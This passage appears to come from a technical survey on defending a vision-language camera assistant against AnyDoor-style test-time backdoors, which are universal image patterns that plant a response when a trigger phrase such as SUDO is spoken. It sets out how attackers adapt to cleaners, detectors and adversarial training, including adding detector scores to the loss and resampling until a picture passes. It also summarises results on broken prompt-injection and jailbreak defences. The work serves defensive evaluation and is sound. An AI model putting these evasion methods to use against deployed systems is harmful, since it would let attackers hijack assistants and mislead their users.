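An attacker who knows the cleaning step can treat it as part of the model. Let $C_r$ be the cleaner, where $r$ stands for any random choices it makes, such as the noise it adds or the position of a crop. In AnyDoor's loss, the attacker replaces the patterned picture $A(x_k)$ with its cleaned version and averages over $r$:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}_r\Big[w_1\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(C_r(A(x_k)),T(t_k));\,y^*\big)+w_2\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(C_r(A(x_k)),t_k);\,M(x_k,t_k)\big)\Big].$$

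The search then favours patterns that still work after cleaning. If the cleaner is a fixed resize or blur, the attacker backpropagates through it to the pixels. If it is random, the attacker draws several values of $r$ at each step and averages the gradients, as AnyDoor already averages over pictures. This averaging is called expectation over transformation, and Su and Balogh used it against ATAC.

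Some cleaners have no useful gradient. Reducing colours to 4 bits, for example, leaves 16 levels, so a small change to a pixel usually has no effect unless it moves the pixel to another level. A gradient attack then stalls, which can make the defence look strong even though a working pattern exists. The attacker can get around this by using a smooth approximation of the rounding to compute the gradient, while still using the real rounding to produce the model's answer.

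How much extra computation the attacker needs depends on the cleaning method. AnyDoor's refinements already require 20 altered copies of each picture at every step. An attacker could apply a random crop or added noise to those same copies, so the number of passes need not rise much. Diffusion restoration takes more computation to attack, because each pass also includes many runs of the diffusion model, and the attacker has to backpropagate through them.

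An attacker who adapts won't always succeed. The pattern already has to meet AnyDoor's two conditions within a limited budget, and having to survive cleaning as well could lower its success rate. But the cleaner has to preserve the features the model needs to answer questions, and an attacker can try to hide the pattern in them. A cleaner strong enough to remove any such pattern may also remove too much of the picture. None of the work discussed here has optimised AnyDoor through a cleaner, so it's unclear how far the 45.5 per cent on noisy DALL-E pictures would recover.

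### A long record of broken defences

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named the problem with stalled attacks in the title of their 2018 paper, *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security*. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) cites that paper and 2020 work by Tramèr and colleagues as evidence that defences against adversarial images repeatedly appear at leading conferences and are then broken by variants of simple, known attacks. Nasr and colleagues see a similar trend in defences against trained-in backdoors and data poisoning, and in unlearning methods.

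They then tested 12 defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers, and others were meant to stop prompt injections, in which a third party plants instructions in material the model reads. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but attackers who adapted succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

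Attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against two defences that change how the prompt presents trusted text, up from as little as 1 per cent with a fixed set of attacks. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent. The most resistant of four detectors let 71 per cent of attacks through. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people found ways past every defence tested. On a smaller set of scenarios tried by both people and an automated search, people collectively succeeded every time and the search succeeded 69 per cent of the time.

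These attacks changed text, so the percentages don't carry over to image cleaning. If anything, image defences are easier to break. Nasr and colleagues describe automated attacks on text as slow and unreliable, whereas projected gradient descent breaks image defences reliably and with little computation. The text results still show that a defence can block most older attacks and yet give almost no protection against an attacker who has studied it.

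### A fair test

A fair test for the camera assistant would follow the same order as a real attack. The operators choose a defence, and the attacker learns what it is before choosing a phrase.

The testers should first finalise the defence and publish it, including its settings, the weights of any cleaning network and the range of its random choices. Only the random draws stay hidden. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the design, a principle that Nasr and colleagues trace to Kerckhoffs in 1883. Their attack got past a defence called MELON 76 per cent of the time without knowledge of how it worked, and 95 per cent with that knowledge. Operators may still gain something by keeping a cleaner secret or changing it often, but a test that relies on secrecy can't separate that gain from the strength of the cleaner.

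The testers should also fix the perturbation budget, which for this attack should include borders, corner patches, and whole-image patterns at several limits. The six-pixel trim would score perfectly against the default border but might do nothing against the rest.

The attacker then picks triggers that the defence's designers haven't seen. These triggers should include odd strings such as SUDO, everyday phrases and whole topics, paired with several target responses, one of which is a function call. The attacker may optimise through the cleaner, make several patterns and keep whichever does best on private pictures. Only success on other pictures and questions counts, because the chosen pattern may have done well on the private pictures by chance.

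A defence that works once may not last, so the test should run for several rounds, perhaps five. After each round, the operators learn the phrase and may change anything they could change in practice, such as the blocklist or the strength of the cleaning. They publish the change, and the attacker computes a pattern for a new phrase. Later rounds may take the attacker less computation, because an earlier pattern that survived the cleaner could serve as a starting point. They may also get harder if the operators learn something general from each attack, and one round isn't enough to tell which effect is larger.

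For each round $j$, the testers should report the attack success rate $S_j(c)$ as a function of $c$, the hours spent on a named GPU, including failed runs. If the rate rises from 5 per cent after one hour to 90 per cent after thirty, the defence has delayed the attacker by about a day, but reporting only the 5 per cent would hide that. Nasr and colleagues ask whether a defence works against an attacker with ample computing power, and they don't regard 24 hours on a cluster of GPUs as real security. Their standard is right for deciding whether to trust a defence with something dangerous. Measuring the delay is still useful here because the attacker must repeat the computation for every new phrase, and a defence that increased the time needed from an hour to several months would make replacing a trigger less worthwhile.

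Alongside each curve, the testers should report how well the defended and undefended models answer questions about clean pictures, and how long each answer takes. Accuracy on questions with known answers would be a better measure than BLEU@4, and some questions should depend on small print or fine texture, since cleaning damages those first. The testers should also count target responses that appear without the trigger.

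Two checks guard against testing a defence with a weak attack. One is to run the attack with the defence switched off, where it should do about as well as published attacks on the same model. The other is to raise the budget until a working attack must succeed. To expose the flaw in an attack on ATAC, Su and Balogh allowed pixel changes of up to 127.5 out of 255, enough to turn any picture a uniform grey. ATAC's accuracy on six datasets rose to 88.7 per cent. No classifier can recognise a uniform grey picture, so the attack must have been failing to use the changes it was allowed.

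The number of test questions matters too. If an attack fails on all 200, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent (with 95 per cent confidence, assuming independent questions). That would be enough for an attacker who can ask thousands of times.

### Defences that have faced something similar

None of the published tests discussed so far meets all of these conditions. Lu and colleagues used the right attack, but they did not optimise their pattern for the alterations and tried only the default phrase. The cleaning tests on commercial models used attacks without triggers. *Forbid Your Attention* refers to "stronger adaptive defenses", but these are defences fitted to the attack, whereas a fair test requires the attack to be fitted to the defence.

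ATAC's evaluation comes closer because the attacker had full access to every component. The defence lost most of its protection against that attacker. However, the evaluation tested only image classification, with a separate perturbation for each picture and a single round.

Xu and colleagues' defence, which rewrites and splits the question instead of cleaning the image, has the best result against an informed attacker. Accuracy fell only slightly when attackers optimised over the possible rewrites. But these attackers could change pixel values by only a sixteenth of AnyDoor's limit for whole-image patterns. They also sought only a wrong answer, so the test didn't involve replacing a phrase or attacking a second time.

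## Detecting the attack without knowing the trigger

The operators of the camera assistant could check the frames for signs of a pattern instead of cleaning them. The pattern is in the picture before anyone says SUDO, so a detector might find it while the assistant is still answering normally. An alarm is enough to make somebody inspect the camera, so the detector doesn't have to recover the right answer.

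### The same marks in every frame

A universal perturbation is detectable because it repeats across images. To imitate a moving camera, Lu and colleagues put the same border on different frames of a video. In four different rooms, a clean camera might record 41, 187, 96 and 230, on a scale from 0 to 255, for one colour value of a pixel near the edge of the picture. If the border covers that pixel, the value is the same in all four rooms, say 203.

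Averaging makes the difference visible across the whole picture. If a pixel's value has a standard deviation of 60 across unrelated scenes, its average over $n$ scenes has a standard deviation of only $60/\sqrt{n}$, which is 6 for 100 scenes. Neighbouring pixels end up with similar averages, so the scenes fade into smooth grey while the border keeps its sharp, random-looking colours.

A whole-image pattern is harder to see because the scene shows through it. The operators can split their frames into two groups, average each group, subtract the broad shading that most scenes share, and compare what remains. If the pattern moves every pixel by $\delta$ and each group has $m$ unrelated scenes with standard deviation $\sigma$, the correlation between the two averages is roughly

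$$\rho \approx \frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2+\sigma^2/m}.$$

For $\delta = 8$, $\sigma = 60$ and 50 scenes per group, this gives 0.47, while a clean camera would give a value close to zero. With $\delta = 32$, AnyDoor's limit, the result would be 0.93. These figures are idealised, but they suggest that a hundred varied frames could reveal even a faint pattern.

The scenes have to vary, because a hundred consecutive frames of one table will mostly show the table. Dust, scratches and a printed time stamp also repeat across frames, so they can cause false alarms. False alarms about a lens do little harm, since the person who comes to wipe it would find any film on it. A pattern made of broad shading could escape detection, because the operators would subtract it along with the ordinary shading.

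Research on watermarks supports the basic idea. *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* (2024) describes how an adversary can average many images to extract a watermark that doesn't depend on their content, and then remove it. Averaging more images gives a better estimate, so the paper advises distributors to reuse each watermark less often. For the same reason, an attacker who uploads pictures would benefit from reusing each trigger less often. Schlarmann and Hein's attack already uses separate perturbations, which leave no common pattern to find.

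Two older detectors of universal perturbations work on one picture at a time. *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) trains a network to remove such patterns from pictures, and a second component examines what the network removed. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) finds the parts of a picture that most influence an image classifier's label, pastes them onto clean pictures, and counts how often those pictures then change to the same label. Because a large patch can change a label just by covering the object, the method repeats the test with meaningless filler in the patch's place. It caught 96.22 per cent of attacks on average and correctly passed 95.36 per cent of clean pictures.

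If the operators pasted AnyDoor's border onto clean pictures, the model should still answer more or less normally unless the question contained the trigger. The only sign of the attack would be some drift in the answers. The operators could compare that drift with the drift caused by a border of random noise, but it would be a much weaker signal than a changed label.

Stateful detectors also compare pictures with one another, but most of them search for similar queries, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026). Such queries can reveal an attacker who is probing a model with many versions of one picture. AnyDoor's attacker probes a private copy of the model, and the pictures that later reach the assistant have only the pattern in common.

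### Signs in a single picture

A single photograph uploaded by a stranger leaves nothing to average, so some detectors examine its texture instead. Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ. On a standard test photograph of peppers, this measure roughly doubled under projected gradient descent, the method AnyDoor uses. A smooth perturbation of the same size changed it by less than 1 per cent, so an attacker who used broad shading would evade the detector.

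*DE-FIVE* (Zhong, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) also measures fine texture, but builds on an earlier finding that adversarial pictures contain less of it than clean ones. Both observations may be correct for the attacks studied, so operators who don't know which attack to expect can't tell whether to set the threshold above or below the normal level.

Other detectors alter the picture and check whether the model's response changes. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) makes ten altered copies by cropping, masking pixels, blurring and JPEG compression. If the encoder's vectors for the copies stay close to those for the original, the picture passes. Otherwise, the model answers the user's question about each of the eleven pictures, and a second check compares the wording of the answers. If they disagree too much, a larger language model combines them into one.

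On three open models, this procedure caught 91.2 to 99.9 per cent of attacked pictures and passed 93 to 96 per cent of clean ones. Varying the alterations was important. One of the attacks, M-Attack, uses cropping in its own optimisation, and on LLaVA, cropping alone did no better against it than no defence. A mixture of alterations restored most of the caption quality.

These attacks change how the model interprets the picture, whatever the user asks. AnyDoor's pattern leaves ordinary answers mostly intact, so the wording check would have less to detect before the trigger appears. The encoder check doesn't depend on the question and could still work, but mild cropping barely weakened AnyDoor's attack, and the encoder's vectors may change just as little.

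Once someone says the trigger, comparing answers becomes more promising. With added noise, AnyDoor's success rate was 74.0 per cent on VQAv2 and 45.5 per cent on the DALL-E pictures. Suppose the assistant answers each question about three separately noised copies. If the copies behave independently, the chance that at least one avoids the target response is

$$1-0.74^3 \approx 59\% \quad\text{and}\quad 1-0.455^3 \approx 91\%.$$

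If a model is run on several noisy copies of an input and one answer is about destroying the world while the others are about a table, the odd answer would be easy to spot, even for operators who have never heard of the trigger SUDO. However, the copies aren't fully independent, and an attacker who accounts for the noise when optimising the attack could make the model fail on all of them.

Research on poisoned models uses the opposite sign, unusual stability. In *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe that a trained-in backdoor gives almost the same response when small patches of the picture change, whereas ordinary answers vary a little. Penalising this excessive consistency during training cut the success of six attacks on one model from about 97–99 per cent to 27–59 per cent. In one of their comparisons, STRIP, an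 older detector that also relies on unusual stability, reduced an attack's success only from 98.2 to 88.5 per cent.

The two signs conflict because the attacks have different origins. Training on poisoned data can make a trigger robust, while a pattern optimised against a clean model often stops working when the picture is altered. A test-time backdoor is the second kind, so instability is the better sign to look for. But an attacker can make the pattern's effect more stable by including more alterations in the optimisation, and it could then look as stable as a clean picture.

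### Unusual attention

The language model receives the picture as a series of image tokens, vectors that each correspond roughly to a small patch of the picture. At each layer, attention weights determine how much each token draws on the others. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *PurMM*, fine-tuned two models on data in which a tenth of the examples paired a picture containing a small black square with a fixed refusal as the answer. Attention in the early layers looked much the same with and without the square, but in the deeper layers it concentrated on the square and gave little weight to the rest of the picture.

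Their defence uses this difference in three steps.

1. At every layer, it averages the attention that each image token receives, sorts the tokens into clusters, and marks the cluster with the highest average. It then pools the marked tokens from all layers.
2. This pool contains many harmless tokens. The defence keeps only those that lie on, or directly next to, a token marked in the deeper half of the model.
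3. It sets the remaining suspicious tokens to zero and has the model answer again.

| Model and test | Attack success, before / after | Score on clean pictures, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, ScienceQA | 99.55% / 0.84% | 87.26 / 84.63 |
| LLaVA-1.5, IconQA | 84.40% / 4.04% | 82.30 / 80.07 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Flickr30k | 83.00% / 5.40% | 71.23 / 66.22 |
| InternVL2.5, ScienceQA | 97.47% / 8.53% | 97.92 / 90.33 |
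| InternVL2.5, IconQA | 93.07% / 31.52% | 97.21 / 93.94 |
| InternVL2.5, Flickr30k | 85.50% / 27.30% | 47.84 / 46.19 |

*Results from Jiang and colleagues. The clean score is accuracy on the two question sets and a caption-quality score on Flickr30k.*

PurMM also raised LLaVA's accuracy on ScienceQA questions about triggered pictures from 0.35 per cent to 83.94 per cent. The defence was much weaker on InternVL, where nearly a third of the attacks on IconQA still worked. It also lowers scores on clean pictures, because it removes tokens from every picture.

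Poisoned fine-tuning taught these models to concentrate on the square, but the camera assistant's model has had no such training on a film. The pattern might still draw attention, since the language model has to get the planted information from somewhere. Even then, removing tokens would be harder. LLaVA-1.5 divides its 336-pixel picture into 24 rows of 24 squares, and AnyDoor's six-pixel border touches all 92 squares around the edge, or 16 per cent of the total. Zeroing their tokens would resemble cropping the picture, and some of the pattern's influence might remain because the encoder mixes information between squares before the language model receives it. A whole-image pattern touches all 576 squares, which leaves no clean region to keep.

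*PIP* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence for an untouched model. Its detector gives the model an irrelevant question, such as "Is there a clock?", and, whatever the answer is, records how much attention the answer's first word gives to each image token at each layer. A simple classifier then labels the attention pattern as normal or abnormal. The researchers trained the classifier on 5,000 clean pictures and attacked versions of the same pictures.

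In tests on InstructBLIP, the detector caught 96.5 per cent of pictures from the kind of attack used in training, with false alarms on about 1 per cent of clean pictures. It caught every picture from an attack on the encoder alone, but false alarms rose to 10 per cent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise to the difference between the two attacks, which is puzzling because false alarms come from clean pictures, and neither attack alters those.

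PIP checks the model's attention as it answers an unrelated question, such as one about a clock. It works without the trigger, and a test-time backdoor leaves the model itself clean, so PIP is a good candidate for detecting one. However, the attacks it was tested on only had to make answers wrong. AnyDoor's pattern must also keep answers to ordinary questions, including the one about a clock, close to the originals. Its loss doesn't require attention to stay normal, so a trace may remain, but probably a fainter one.

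*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses the encoder's output instead. It compares each picture with 70 general phrases about topics such as animals, vehicles and food, and summarises the similarities in 43 numbers, some of which describe how the similarities change when the picture shifts or blurs slightly. A small classifier then scores the result.

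The measure of success is the chance that the detector scores a random attacked picture higher than a random clean one, where guessing gives 50 per cent. The detector reached at least 95 per cent in 41 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack. It still reached over 90 per cent when trained on one attack and tested on others. Checking a picture took about 30 milliseconds on an A100 GPU, fast enough for a camera. Like PIP, this detector doesn't depend on the user's question. However, its tests used image classifiers, and the attacks pushed each picture away from its correct label, which AnyDoor doesn't need to do.

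### Answers that ignore the question

In a model with a trained-in visual trigger, the image can determine the output regardless of the question. *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a detector called Trap on Text that relies on this effect.

The detector keeps the picture and replaces every token of the question with a random one. A clean model should give a different answer to the resulting gibberish, and with less confidence. If the two answers share a phrase of a set minimum length, the detector treats the picture as suspicious. It then computes the average entropy of each answer, a measure of how uncertain the model was about each token:

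$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_i p_t^{(i)}\log p_t^{(i)},$$

where $T$ is the answer's length and $p_t^{(i)}$ the probability of word piece $i$ at position $t$. If the entropy hardly changes between the two answers, the detector reports a backdoor.

On the same two models as PurMM, this method cut the attack success rate from over 91 per cent to at most 0.30 per cent, with almost no loss in performance on clean pictures. When the attackers varied the wording of the target response, between 3.8 and 4.5 per cent of attacks still succeeded.

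Rong and colleagues define their attack as one in which the triggered picture produces the target response for every question. A test-time backdoor behaves differently, since AnyDoor's first condition requires normal answers to questions without the trigger. If a user asks "SUDO, what is on the table?", randomising the tokens removes SUDO along with the rest of the question. The model no longer gives the planted response, and because the answer has changed, the detector classifies the picture as clean.

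Their closest test used a trigger in two parts, a visual mark and the word "banana" in the question. When the mark was a black square, the defence reduced attack success from 32.02 to 4.46 per cent. But if the attack had needed the word, replacing it should have hidden the backdoor from the detector, so the picture alone may have controlled many of the successful responses. This attack is also a poor stand-in for AnyDoor's default border attack, because it succeeded only a third of the time without the defence, while AnyDoor's worked on 89.5 per cent of VQAv2 questions against LLaVA-1.5.

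Even without a phrase trigger, a perturbation's effect on an unmodified model can depend on the question. *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that LLaVA's general descriptions of pictures perturbed to hide their main object were completely wrong, but that it could still answer most questions about other details. The detector in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) compares how closely the picture matches a harmful request before and after denoising, so it needs the request to be present.

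Operators could reverse the test and look for too much sensitivity. If deleting one word changes the answer from "I want to destroy the whole world together" to "There is a laptop on the table", that word may be a trigger. Checking an eight-word question would take eight extra answers. This might expose an odd string such as SUDO, but deleting an ordinary word can also change an answer completely, and a topic trigger has no single word to delete. For a question about stocks, operators would do better to compare the answers with and without the photograph of a bridge. If the model mentions GameStop only when the photograph is included, the photograph is influencing an answer it should not affect. Neither test has published results against a test-time backdoor, and both work only after the user has asked the triggering question.

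### Most alarms will be false

A detector that makes few mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. For example, a service might receive a million pictures a day, 100 of which carry the attack. Its detector might catch 99 per cent of attacked pictures and wrongly flag 5 per cent of clean ones, the false-alarm rate that Kadvil and colleagues set for their first check. It would then catch 99 attacked pictures but also flag 49,995 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 500 would be real.

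For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag no more than about one clean picture in 10,000. The false-alarm rates reported for SentiNet, PIP and VALD are between 1 and 10 per cent, at least a hundred times too high. Researchers often test on equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures, which hides the problem. Zhang and colleagues also tested with ten clean pictures for each attacked one, and even at that ratio half of PIP's alarms were false with the encoder attack.

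The harm from false alarms depends on what the service does after an alarm. Refusing 50,000 innocent users a day would be unacceptable, but the service may be able to send their pictures to a slower check. VALD's full procedure takes 22.9 seconds per picture, compared with 1.8 seconds for an undefended answer, so 50,000 alarms would add about 290 hours of GPU time a day to the 500 hours the service already needs.

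An attack on the camera assistant is easier to detect because a film affects every frame, so the operators can count alarms across many frames even if the detector examines each one separately. With the same detector, 100 frames from a clean camera would produce about 5 alarms, and 100 frames taken through the film would produce about 99. Frames of one scene tend to share their errors, so the operators should again take them from different rooms.

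### Fingerprints of a known pattern

After finding a film, the operators could store its pattern and check new frames against it. This would work well against the same film on another camera, or against copies of a perturbed photograph that people have already downloaded. It would probably fail if the attacker computed a new pattern, for the same reason a blocklist would. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) cites Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' finding that many different universal perturbations have little in common.

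Detecting a pattern by its effect on the encoder might work for longer than detecting it by its pixels. Zhong and colleagues take a small set of known malicious pictures (4 to 32 in their illustrations), mask random parts of each, and average the resulting shifts in the encoder's output into one reference vector. They classify a new picture as malicious if masking it shifts the output in a similar direction. This could catch a new pattern that disturbs the encoder in the same way as the old ones. It is an open question whether a pattern for a new phrase would do so, and an attacker who knows the reference vector can design a pattern that produces a different shift.

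### Adding the detector to the loss

Let $s(x)$ be the detector's score for picture $x$, with an alarm when the score exceeds $\eta$. An attacker who knows the detector can add a third term to AnyDoor's loss:

$$\frac{w_3}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\; s(A(x_k))-\eta\big).$$

The term is zero when the detector accepts the patterned pictures and grows as they become more suspicious, so the search favours patterns that plant the response without being flagged. With PIP as the detector, each sample picture would need one more pass per step for the question about the clock. In AnyDoor's default setting without frequency averaging, that would raise the maximum total from 40,000 passes to 60,000. Where a detector has no useful gradient, as with PurMM's clustering, the attacker could penalise concentrated attention instead. Jiang and colleagues tested attackers who used two or three black squares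 to spread the attention. The success rate stayed below 4 per cent, but those attackers did not optimise anything against the defence.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested attacks optimised against their detector. Its score, mostly above 95 per cent in the standard tests, fell to between 76.9 and 86.0 per cent. Four older methods based on distances between the encoder's vectors scored from 61.7 to 78.4 per cent when attacked the same way. The newer detector was still somewhat useful, but at those scores it would miss many attacks or flag many clean pictures.

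Some attackers won't need a gradient. *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2024) points out that someone with a local copy of the model and detector can generate many examples and send only those that pass. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's full detector caught 92.85 per cent of attacked pictures in one test. If the tries were independent, an attacker would need about 14 on average to get one picture through. This approach works better for individual photographs than for a film, where a single pattern has to pass in nearly every frame.

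Comparing frames from many rooms is harder to evade, because a film on the lens has to repeat its pattern in every frame. Chou and colleagues found a similar constraint in their 2018 tests on classifiers, where making a patch inconspicuous enough to escape SentiNet also stopped it from working on most pictures. An attacker who uploads photographs can rotate among several patterns, but must run a full optimisation for each. An attacker who uses a film can't rotate patterns, but could try soft, broad shading that resembles a smudge.

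## Training the model to resist any such perturbation

Retraining can make the camera assistant's model less sensitive to pixel changes in general, so it may be worth paying for even though the model contains no backdoor to remove. If no pattern within the perturbation budget could change the model's answers much, the attacker would gain nothing by switching to a new phrase.

The usual method is adversarial training, a contest between the model and an attack that runs inside the training program. For each batch of pictures, the attack finds perturbations that raise the model's loss as far as possible. The training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those perturbed pictures. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, write the contest as

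$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the model $f_\theta$ and $y$ is the correct answer for picture $x$. The attack computes new perturbations as the weights change, so the model can't do well just by memorising a fixed set. Those extra passes make the method expensive. According to Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, adversarial training often adds five to ten times the computation of ordinary training.

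### One pattern shared by every picture

In that formula every picture gets its own perturbation, while a film on a lens adds the same one to all of them. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, therefore moved the maximum outside the average:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

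Computing a universal perturbation from scratch after every change of the weights would take far too long. Shafahi and colleagues instead keep one pattern throughout training and improve it a little at a time:

1. Add the current pattern to a batch of pictures and adjust the weights to lower the loss.
2. Move the pattern one step in the direction that raises the loss on that batch.
3. Pull the pattern back into the budget and go on to the next batch.

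This doubles the cost of training. A cheaper version gets both updates from a single backward pass and adds almost nothing.

These results are dated, since they come from image classifiers of 2018 and earlier. On CIFAR-10, a set of thumbnail photographs, universal patterns that changed pixels by up to 8 out of 255 cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy to 9.2 per cent. Universal adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 91.8 per cent and lowered accuracy on clean pictures only from 95.2 to 93.5 per cent. Training against a separate perturbation for each picture took longer and did worse, with 86.1 per cent under attack and 87.3 per cent on clean pictures. Universal training was less effective on the larger photographs in ImageNet. With changes of up to 10, it raised AlexNet's accuracy under attack from 3.9 to 42.0 per cent, or to 28.3 per cent in a version that needs less computation.

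Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, doubted that a slowly updated pattern could keep up with the changing weights. Their method computes new patterns for every batch:

1. Split the batch into groups, which they call heaps, of up to 64 pictures.
2. For each heap, run a few steps of projected gradient descent to find one perturbation that raises the average loss over the whole heap.
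3. Add each perturbation to the pictures in its heap and adjust the weights.

A heap of one picture gives ordinary adversarial training, and larger heaps come closer to the universal case. Let $\rho$ be the greatest average loss an attacker can cause, using one pattern for all pictures, one per heap or one per picture. Then

$$\rho_{\text{universal}}\le\rho_{\text{heap}}\le\rho_{\text{picture}},$$

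because an attacker who may choose a different pattern for each picture is free to choose the same one every time. A model that withstands every single-picture perturbation within a budget therefore withstands every universal one within it too. In practice, training only covers the perturbations that its own attack manages to find, and a guarantee requires a different kind of training.

Mummadi and colleagues measured the smallest limit on pixel changes at which a universal attack succeeded. On part of ImageNet, the limit needed to mislabel three quarters of the pictures rose from 8.4 to 25.6 out of 255, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 77.6 to 72.7 per cent. They also tested a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, where the attack had to make the network report a different street, chosen in advance. The attack needed a limit of 19.9 against the original network, 62.5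 after ordinary adversarial training and 111.7 after the shared version. A better attack might succeed at lower limits.

At these strengths the patterns were clearly visible and contained shapes from the target street. Mummadi and colleagues explain that a universal pattern can add structure to a picture but can't erase the details of scenes the attacker has never seen. So even when hardening doesn't stop a film, it may make the film easier to notice.

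### Adding the trigger to the contest

AnyDoor's attacker chooses a trigger and a target response as well as a pattern. Let $M_0$ be the original model, $M_\theta$ the model in training, and $J_\theta(\delta;T,y^*)$ the two-term loss that Lu and colleagues minimise, computed on the current weights. For a given trigger $T$ and target response $y^*$, the attacker's best pattern within the budget $B$ is

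$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta\in B}J_\theta(\delta;T,y^*).$$

The defender wants the model to answer as if the pattern weren't there, with or without the trigger, even for the most damaging choice of phrase and response:

$$\min_\theta\max_{T,\,y^*}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(M_\theta(x_k+\delta^*,T(t_k));M_0(x_k,T(t_k))\big)+\mathcal{L}\big(M_\theta(x_k+\delta^*,t_k);M_0(x_k,t_k)\big)\Big].$$

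Solving this directly looks infeasible. AnyDoor's default setting needs up to 40,000 passes for one phrase and one response, so a fresh attack at each of 10,000 training steps would take up to 400 million passes, not counting the search for the worst phrase. That search also can't follow gradients through words. Shafahi and colleagues' shortcut might help if the defender kept a pool of phrases, each with its own pattern, and improved one pattern at every step. None of the work discussed here has tried this.

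Training on the trigger that the operators have already found would take much less work. They could put the recovered pattern on thousands of pictures, add SUDO to the questions and fine-tune the model to answer normally. But the model could satisfy this training by ignoring the word SUDO, which would amount to a blocklist stored in the weights, or by ignoring that one pattern. The classifier that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned on ten known patterns was still easy to fool with a new one. Mummadi and colleagues suspect that such methods overfit to a fixed set of patterns.

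Recomputing the pattern during training would deal with the overfitting to patterns, but the model could still learn to ignore the word. Perhaps resistance learned with one phrase would carry over to others, since every pattern passes through the same encoder. Testing this would require an experiment with held-out phrases.

### Hardening the encoder needs no list of triggers

The encoder receives the picture and never the question. A defender can therefore leave the words out of the contest altogether, as a method called FARE does. Schlarmann and Hein, who later built the Visual Memory Injection attack, were among the researchers who introduced it in 2024. If $\phi_0$ is the original encoder and $\phi_\theta$ the one in training, the contest becomes

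$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|\phi_\theta(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2\Big].$$

The attack moves the picture's vectors as far as it can from their original values, and the training moves them back toward those values. The formula includes no trigger, target response or label for the picture. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) contrasts this with TeCoA, an earlier method that trains the encoder to match perturbed pictures with category names and tends to overfit to those categories.

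If the vectors hardly move, the language model receives nearly the same input with the film as without it, whatever phrase the attacker picks next. But training only reduces the shift, which leaves a weakness. An attacker who computes gradients through the whole model will search for the small shifts that affect the language model most.

*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) notes that a hardened encoder can replace the ordinary one in a finished multimodal model, so the operators don't have to retrain the language model. A small laboratory can also afford to do the hardening. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two A100 chips in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*. Their method keeps FARE's goal and also trains the encoder to place each perturbed picture closer to its own caption than to the most similar wrong one.

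With the ordinary encoder, LLaVA-1.5 answered 76.7 per cent of VQAv2 questions correctly on clean pictures and 1.5 per cent under an attack that changed pixels by up to 4 out of 255. With the FARE encoder, it answered 67.6 per cent correctly on clean pictures and 33.0 per cent under attack. With the encoder trained with captions, the figures were 66.7 and 34.5 per cent. Both hardened encoders lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about ten points, and the attack still cut their accuracy by about half.

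*Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, a survey by Fu and Zhang (2026), might lead the operators to prefer cleaning inputs to training the model. It compares defences for CLIP against pixel changes of at most 1 out of 255. Under attack, the hardened encoder FARE classified 11.7 per cent of food photographs correctly, while the counter-perturbation method TTC classified 57.8 per cent correctly. But TTC failed almost completely when Su and Balogh attacked it with full knowledge of how it works. A hardened encoder's defence is in its weights, so an attacker who computes gradients on it already accounts for the defence. The survey's ranking may therefore depend heavily on what the attacker knew.

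### Multimodal models with adversarial training

Two groups in 2025 put much more computation into the encoder. Malik and colleagues took encoders of 632 million and one billion parameters that other researchers had already hardened on web-scale data and then on ImageNet. They trained LLaVA around these encoders with its usual training procedure, which lets the language model adapt to the hardened encoder's output.

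Wang, Xie and colleagues trained an encoder from scratch to resist perturbations, using about 5.8 billion image samples. This took around a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. They then trained the multimodal model itself against attacks that try to make it predict a wrong next word, which took about a day and a half on 32 A5000 GPUs. When they tried this second stage with an ordinary encoder, the model collapsed, so the first stage was necessary.

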